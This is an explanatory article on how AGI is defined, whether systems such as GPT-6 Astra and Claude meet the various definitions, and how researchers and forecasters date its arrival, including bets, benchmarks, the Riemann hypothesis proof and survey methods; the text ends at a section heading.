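TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had made a similar claim in March, when he cited the popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call on 26 August, however, he had called the milestone senseless, arguing that AGI had already arrived for some tasks and that the important thing was that AI was now doing profitable work.

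"AGI for some tasks" is a contradiction under almost any definition, since generality is the point of the term. TechSpot thinks Huang is simply trying to sell more chips. He benefits if customers believe him, so his word is very weak evidence, but his claim could still be true. Whether Astra meets any serious test of AGI is a separate question.

### Did the end of the clause lead to the declaration?

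Brockman's briefing came just over four months after the April agreement. Nobody at OpenAI has said that the new agreement affected the timing, so any link is an inference. Brockman encouraged the inference that OpenAI started talking about AGI once it could do so without consequences, because he mentioned the contract when somebody asked whether he was making a formal declaration.

The incentives make the link less obvious. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI if the panel agreed, so removing the clause took away a reason to make the claim. It also took away the risks, such as the panel publicly rejecting the claim or Microsoft disputing whether a remark at a press briefing counted as a declaration. If the clause had been holding OpenAI back, it did so by making casual remarks like those in September risky.

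There is some evidence against even this version. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In December 2025, with the panel still in place, he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that OpenAI might already have passed AGI without noticing, Windows Central reports. The clause evidently did not stop him from speculating in public, though he stopped short of saying "we're there".

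OpenAI also had other reasons to speak up that week. Astra had just done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3. Fried notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced new models within days of it. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Huang was never a party to the clause, so its end cannot explain why he said the same thing three days later.

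The April agreement reduced the consequences of Brockman's remarks, but it is unclear from the record whether he would have made them without it.

### What the other companies call it

Google DeepMind makes the most use of AGI as a technical term. Its researchers produced the *Levels of AGI* scale and the proposal for cognitive profiles. In April 2025 the company published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on preventing severe harm. Because a machine's dangers depend on what it can do, the paper specifies that it is about systems at the Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

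The paper treats AGI as a research goal, with a threshold that critics can dispute. They can argue that it is too high, or that a less capable system would already be dangerous. DeepMind's blog post about the paper uses a considerably lower threshold for a general audience, describing AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

Anthropic mostly avoids the term. Dario Amodei objected in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it was imprecise and had collected hype and associations with science fiction. He instead used "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. Anthropic used "powerful AI" in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House.

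Anthropic's standard for "powerful AI" is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, so the company has changed the target as well as the label. 虎嗅网 sums up the standard as the acceleration of scientific research. The new name probably does not avoid hype, since Amodei's summary of powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is at least as exciting as the term he rejected.

Meta has shifted from speaking of general intelligence to speaking of superintelligence. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called building general intelligence the company's long-term vision. By June 2025 he had reorganised Meta's AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs. That July he wrote in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own, to help them pursue their goals, create things and be better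 friends.

The letter gave no test for superintelligence. It contrasted Meta's aims with those of companies that wanted to automate all valuable work, which sounds a lot like a reference to OpenAI's Charter. Meta was offering enormous pay packages that summer to hire its rivals' best researchers. Using a more ambitious word than its rivals did probably helped it recruit, much as "AGI" had helped OpenAI ten years earlier.

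Microsoft followed in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence". Nine days earlier, the new contract with OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to pursue AGI independently, and the timing suggests that the contract influenced the announcement. Suleyman wanted very capable systems, often specialized in a single field, that stay within limits and under human control. His leading example was medicine.

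At Microsoft, "superintelligence" can refer to something less general than AGI, such as a system that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but does little else. That would usually be called superhuman narrow AI, like Deep Blue, rather than superintelligence.

### How AGI and superintelligence became the same goal

OpenAI once distinguished AGI from superintelligence. When it set up a team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, it said it had chosen that word over AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. Yet earlier that year it had described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which could easily describe superintelligence too.

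The difference in level also mattered less as AGI seemed to get closer. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) follows Altman's language through that year. In a January post, he wrote that he was confident of knowing how to build AGI and that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. By August he no longer found the term "AGI" useful. A company that says it knows how to reach one goal needs another, such as superintelligence, to justify its next round of spending.

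OpenAI also gave a more principled reason. The Decoder quotes a March 2025 post in which the company said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single, sudden moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. This fits how unevenly AI has developed. If a system's last abilities reach human level years after its first, it might arguably be a superintelligence in most respects by the time it qualifies as an AGI.

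By October 2025, Altman had more or less stopped choosing between "AGI" and other terms. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* asked him for one idea that would explain all of OpenAI's recent deals, he began, "we're trying to build very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did aim for something more concrete that autumn: a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would rather "define what that means" than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The Decoder objects that this lets the company choose the criteria once it is ready to meet them. That is a fair objection, but outsiders could at least examine what such a system had discovered, which they cannot do with a spiritual concept.

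## Has AGI already been reached?

AGI has arrived under some definitions but not others, and nobody has run the tests that several definitions require. People who think AGI has arrived and people who don't agree on most of what current models can do. They disagree about what else general intelligence requires and how much a machine's answers reveal about its intelligence. Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived without defining it, but several researchers had already argued more carefully for the same conclusion.

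### The case for yes

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made their case in 2023, when the leading chatbots still got simple arithmetic wrong. They predicted that people would look back on these models as the first true AGIs, just as people now regard ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it for many kinds of calculation that its predecessors could not handle. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

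1. A system has general intelligence if it performs competently on a wide range of tasks, including tasks its designers never had in mind.
2. Language models do this, on almost any topic and in dozens of languages.
3. Mistakes do not disqualify a system, since people make them too. Neither does a lack of consciousness, which nobody can measure.
4. Language models therefore have general intelligence.

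The second premise depends mainly on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the user's request rather than from its training data. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "push" and "pull". A user can explain the idea in one sentence, and the model can try it immediately.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results can be measured. This excludes cooking dinner, and probably also comforting a friend, because there is no agreed way to score it.

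Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. But some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. He may be right, but these systems are unfamiliar, so the claim needs evidence from tests of reasoning as well as fluency.

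Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued for the same conclusion in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. They relied on a comparison with people:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or can do every mental task.
2. Other people recognise it from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
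3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. The best language models supply at least as much of it as most people do.
5. Those models therefore have general intelligence.

According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at student olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because so few people achieve it. They conclude that the best models have already reached the first two.

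The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the third premise in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He imagined an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. Its replies would be perfect, but it would not be at all intelligent. Maudlin concludes that the origin of an answer matters as well as its quality. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but should look harder after learning that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

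Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly concede this point. They accept that a person who passes a law exam can probably handle related legal questions, while a model that its developers tuned for the exam may not. So a machine should have to pass more tests than a person, and less familiar ones, before it is credited with the same ability. Maudlin goes further and holds that no performance could be enough. But if AGI means the ability to do certain tasks, a lookup table that could do them all would be an AGI. His objection then concerns intelligence in some deeper sense, which a test of abilities does not try to measure.

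Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of those tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call this an "anthropocentric bias" and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But their own definition compares machines with humans, so they can hardly object when critics do the same. Leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as *Levels of AGI* does, would have been simpler.

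### What the critics find missing

Joscha Bach objects that today's models have to read far more than any person does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This reply works if AGI means having abilities, but not if it means being able to acquire them. The speed of learning matters to employers when a job changes and workers have to adapt.

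Astra's results provide a better reply, since it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. But the move count leaves out training, so it does not answer Bach's point about how much Astra had read beforehand. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, adds that what Astra learns in a game "dies with the run".

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades designing thinking machines, told Musser after using Astra that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. But most people never have an important new idea either, and we still consider them generally intelligent, so Goertzel is a demanding comparison.

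Some evidence for his view comes from more ordinary creative work. *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra's August review of AI progress, includes a test in which a model has to turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure game. The game must last at least ten hours and be as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired example of the form. Two AI models, Sol and Fable, agreed that AI clearly could not do this yet. Many human writers could not do it either, so the result is stronger evidence that AI lacks professional-level originality than that it lacks general intelligence.

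Gary Marcus thinks reliability in open-ended work is still missing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the model's release, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He thought it would do best in verifiable domains, such as mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked quickly and accurately. The results on the freelance projects support his view, since the best agent completed only about one in six of them in July.

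Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and assert them with confidence. Another commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly what the limits of her knowledge are, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. This matters at work because a manager can plan around a weakness an employee admits to.

Benjamin Todd (2026) gives a different reply in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He finds rapid progress even in subjects such as philosophical argument and estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but it concedes Marcus's point on whether AGI has already arrived.

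Some critics also require an AGI to set its own goals. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and say that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that *general* intelligence might require it, because adapting to new situations includes forming new goals. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so Chen and colleagues' argument cannot show that a model meets the Charter's definition.

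### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has also put his standard in writing. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was much more optimistic. They agreed on ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
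| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel of judges will decide. The ten successes must not come from ten completely separate systems, but the bet allows some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

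Six of the tasks are at the first two levels, so a system that passes eight must do at least two of the four hardest. Probably nobody could do two of those and the other six. A machine that passed eight would therefore be a very convincing AGI, but a machine might match an ordinary adult at everything and still fail.

Marcus, who is a party to the bet, wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the bet's ten tasks. The judges have not ruled. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded forecasts, found that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025, but not any four of the ten.

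Some of the tasks now look close to being achieved. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones. For the proof task, the bet's clarified terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. AI has since produced some impressive computer-checked proofs, but a few successes on selected problems don't show that it could handle every paper in a set chosen by someone else.

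### Astra against the older tests

The AGI Society checked Astra against the tests researchers had proposed over the decades. Astra had direct results on many modern benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions. It had also nearly completed ARC-AGI-3.

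For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. This was a demanding standard when people wrote programs by hand. But nobody can fully trace how a large neural network arrives at a particular sentence, so even a mediocre limerick might now pass if the test is read literally.

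The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its survey includes the Piaget-MacGyver Room, the coffee test, a test for robot students and Nilsson's employment test, as well as research on robots and driverless cars. Some of these also require a robot, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

If one GPT model passes the Turing test, the next will not necessarily pass too. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was human far more often than GPT-4o did, even when it was not given a character to play. Later models are usually more capable, but one trained to be candid about being a machine might do worse on the test.

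The same problem arises with a famous result from the week of Astra's launch. Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. According to OpenAI, that model was more capable than Astra, which only helped to formalise and verify the proof. The proof therefore shows that OpenAI can build a system that makes such discoveries, but not that Astra can make them.

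Counting successes by different systems together would again let a collection of narrow systems pass for AGI. Companies can avoid this objection by combining their systems into one product. Musser notes that language models can already call on other software to make up for their weaknesses. A product that can choose the right component for any job a user gives it could reasonably count as a single general system, even if none of its components is general.

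### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody at a dinner the evening before had asked him whether AI was still several years away from proving it, and that he had advised against being sure of such things any more.

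Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it.

Aaronson's title mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics use for language models that they say only recombine what they have read. According to some versions of that criticism, language models must fail on truly new problems. Mathematicians had failed to solve this problem for 167 years, so that prediction was wrong, although the proof doesn't settle whether Claude understands mathematics as a person does.

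It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier attempt hints at how much the guidance helped. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a staff member challenging an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but unexpectedly improved a long-standing result about how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis. That attempt was no later than August, so the successful one may have used a better model as well as better guidance.

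Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. That standard is too strict, because nearly everyone on Earth has general intelligence but would have been useless to Alpöge even with guidance. The need for guidance does matter for definitions that require autonomy, and it probably disqualifies the proof from the bet, which requires discoveries made with little or no human involvement.

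Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and had taught mathematicians no general lessons. The page count was out of date within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%. That would be about 1,100 pages if the page count fell in proportion.

The proof, like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, is much stronger evidence of peak ability than of generality. Claude does many other things, but the proof doesn't show that. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because the proof checker Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, which no program can do for a bad speech or business plan.

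Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes making AI better at making AI. In October, after an earlier set of results from OpenAI, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that AI mathematics might be a real step towards AGI, or might not generalise at all beyond verifiable subjects. Both men treat the results as evidence about tasks that somebody can check, and Yudkowsky thinks this category is large enough to be dangerous.

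### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser observes that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after every advance to keep them apart, while AI companies now try to erase it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig advised critics to wait a few weeks before declaring that AI had failed another test, because newer models kept passing such tests. In *Episode 18* (2023) of their podcast, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the standard themselves in that essay. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) likened announcements that AGI had arrived to Marvin Minsky's supposed belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision.

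Forrester accuses Marcus specifically of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but after Huang's announcement he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint that the tasks are too hard is fair, but Marcus did not move the goalposts, because he agreed to the tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out.

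Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra, since a standard written down early is harder to change later. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work in one domain under close supervision. That standard seems too low, because such a system is hard to distinguish from narrow AI.

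Replacing an old test with a new one is fair if the new test's designers can say what the old one failed to measure. Chollet could do this for chess, but it is harder for anyone who once offered the Riemann hypothesis as a test and now finds it unimportant. Yudkowsky says the Riemann hypothesis was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, though such AI need not be general.

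Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, compares reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving New York knows where to head, but the area's borders are vague. In Vacaville, about an hour from San Francisco, two passengers could disagree in good faith about whether they had arrived. They would not have disagreed in Nebraska, so the fact that serious people now argue about whether AGI has arrived is some evidence that it is near.

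Comparing progress toward AGI to a car trip to San Francisco makes it look more even than it is, because AI's abilities don't all advance together. AI is already past the destination in mathematics, but may still be far from it in making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether AI is close enough also depends on what it is needed for, just as Vacaville might be close enough for somebody who wants Californian weather but not for somebody with a meeting in downtown San Francisco.

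### The answer under each definition

Even the person who coined the term has taken a side. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in spring 2026 that the physicist who invented it, evidently Mark Gubrud, had recently said that AGI was already here. The table applies the main definitions to the evidence up to December 2026:

| Definition | Has AI met it? | Main reason |
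|---|---|---|
| Competent at many tasks it was not trained for (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | Language models have done this since about 2023 |
| As flexible and competent as individual people (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, for mental tasks | Expert results in many fields, though its errors are less predictable than a person's |
| Able to replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation (Gubrud) | Not shown | Gubrud says yes, but no test covers this range of work |
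| Self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn new kinds of problem (Goertzel and Pennachin) | Partly untested | Models can learn new problems, but there is no agreed test of self-understanding |
| At least as capable as a person at most tasks (*Levels of AGI*) | Untested | Nobody has agreed on the tasks or run them all on one system |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No | Agents fail most freelance projects, and the Charter's wording includes physical work |
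| Learns any new skill as efficiently as a person (Chollet) | Untested beyond small games | Astra's result covers one kind of task and leaves out what it learned in training |
| Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No for GPT-5; untested for 2026 models | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Does eight of the ten tasks in the bet (Marcus and Brundage) | No | Marcus counted none in September, and the judges have not ruled |

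People who say AGI has been reached mostly require breadth and a reasonable level of skill, while those who say it hasn't also require reliability, autonomy or the absence of serious gaps. The public tends to imagine a machine that could take over a person's whole job, which is closer to the second standard.

Running Hendrycks and colleagues' ten sets of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be a fairly easy way to fill in one of the untested entries. The first score to check would be storing new memories, where GPT-5 got zero, because anything below full marks there would mean the model isn't AGI by their definition.

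## How far off do researchers and forecasters think AGI is?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI range from the following year to the second half of the century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, therefore asks "Time Until What?" before comparing recent predictions.

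### Three forecasts of three events

Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Shane Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, told an interviewer that "minimal AGI" had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, as summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

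| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April and May 2026 | A commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | If it happens before 2100, a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

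A system could meet Legg's definition by handling letters, household budgets and travel plans about as well as most people do. It would meet the institute's only if it outperformed nine out of ten workers in every desk job in the economy, including actuaries and patent lawyers. Falling short in a single occupation could delay the date by years. A footnote in the institute's own article gives yet another definition, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

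Hassabis's definition sounds close to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s, while Hassabis expects his version by 2029.

The institute's medians also assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The experts expected three-quarters of the 80% to fall by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to separate questions.

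Definitions do not explain the whole difference. The forecasting group Sentinel asked its members when they expected a harder event, a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Each member's median fell between 2028 and 2050, and the middle one was 2031. The institute's experts expected an easier event almost two decades later than that. The institute's survey closed on 11 May 2026, four months before an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so some of its panellists may have changed their forecasts since.

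### How people make these forecasts

In surveys, many researchers each give a few dates for AGI. One might give it a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will come in the 2030s and another is certain that it won't come before 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040, which neither of them believes.

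*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and members of the public. The same people answer questions every month, so the organisers can check early answers against events. The panel settles vague questions in an unusual way. Its members were asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. People already argue about whether AGI is here, so agreement could come years after AGI is built.

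*Introducing LEAP* records that an earlier report from the institute presented answers about a scenario of rapid AI progress as plain probabilities, and that the institute reworded it after a critic, titotal, objected. The report now explains that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. An expert could give that answer while being quite sure that progress will be slower.

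Extrapolation starts from a measured trend and asks when it will reach some threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It concerns an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method tracks how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed, beyond the normal 1x, doubles at a steady rate:

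months to wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that u was 2, U was 20 and d was 5. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Other plausible inputs move the date a long way:

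| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | About May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | About November 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | About spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest believable speed-up. The 20x threshold is a guess too, and an automated coder is still not an AGI. The threshold is even less certain in forecasts that extrapolate time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can finish, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough.

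Hassabis's dates are personal judgements. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He then shortened his forecast to two to three years, which moved the latest date in his range from mid-2031 to late 2029 in about four months. Legg's forecast has been steadier. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028.

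### Every task or every occupation?

In the largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. The survey collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

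The two events should happen at nearly the same time, since occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. Both questions asked researchers to consider feasibility and ignore the speed of adoption, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps "task" made researchers think of something small enough for a computer, while "occupation" made them think of a whole person with patients or pupils, but the answers alone don't show whether that is the reason.

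Different people answered the two questions, so no researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But the change of wording moved the date from 2047 to 2116, a shift more than three times the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the institute's experts' forecast of 2050. A headline that gives either date is close to meaningless unless it includes the question researchers were asked.

The answers also changed quickly. A year earlier, AI Impacts had asked nearly identical questions and got 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. The later survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, put those dates 13 and 48 years earlier. Changes this large in one year suggest that the researchers had no very firm basis for either date.

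### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". That hadn't happened by 1985 and still hasn't. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the reigning champion in a match.

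*Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reprints the results of four surveys from 2011 to 2013 on when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Respondents collectively put the chance at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The middle date was 2040 among people attending AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited AI researchers, which suggests that people who choose to work on AGI tend to expect it sooner. Nobody can judge these forecasts yet, because an event with a 10% chance of happening by 2022 most likely would not have happened by then.

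Forecasts about the past two years are easier to check, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most were too slow. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A less flattering record for the optimists comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which had settled five well-known predictions by September and graded four as missed. The table combines examples from both with others:

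| Forecast | What happened | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Still not reached | Too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed | Too early |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | Too early |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed | Too early |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 | Too late |
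| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July | Too late |

The institute's panel also made forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon. In the April and May survey, the three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within that range.

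In these examples, people tended to expect too much too soon when predicting whole jobs or all of human ability, and too little when predicting test scores, mathematics and sales. But Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was about a single activity, and the Ledger counts it as missed. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

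Under most definitions, predictions of AGI are of the first kind. The recent underestimates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that AGI will arrive sooner than forecast, because a model can do well on a mathematics test years before it can take over a mathematician's job. The Ledger also doesn't prove that enthusiasts are usually wrong, because it covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

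Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. In January 2026 he moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). That forecast was already out of date when the article appeared in October. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had judged in August that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November he and his colleagues brought their dates forward again.

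### AI that speeds up AI research

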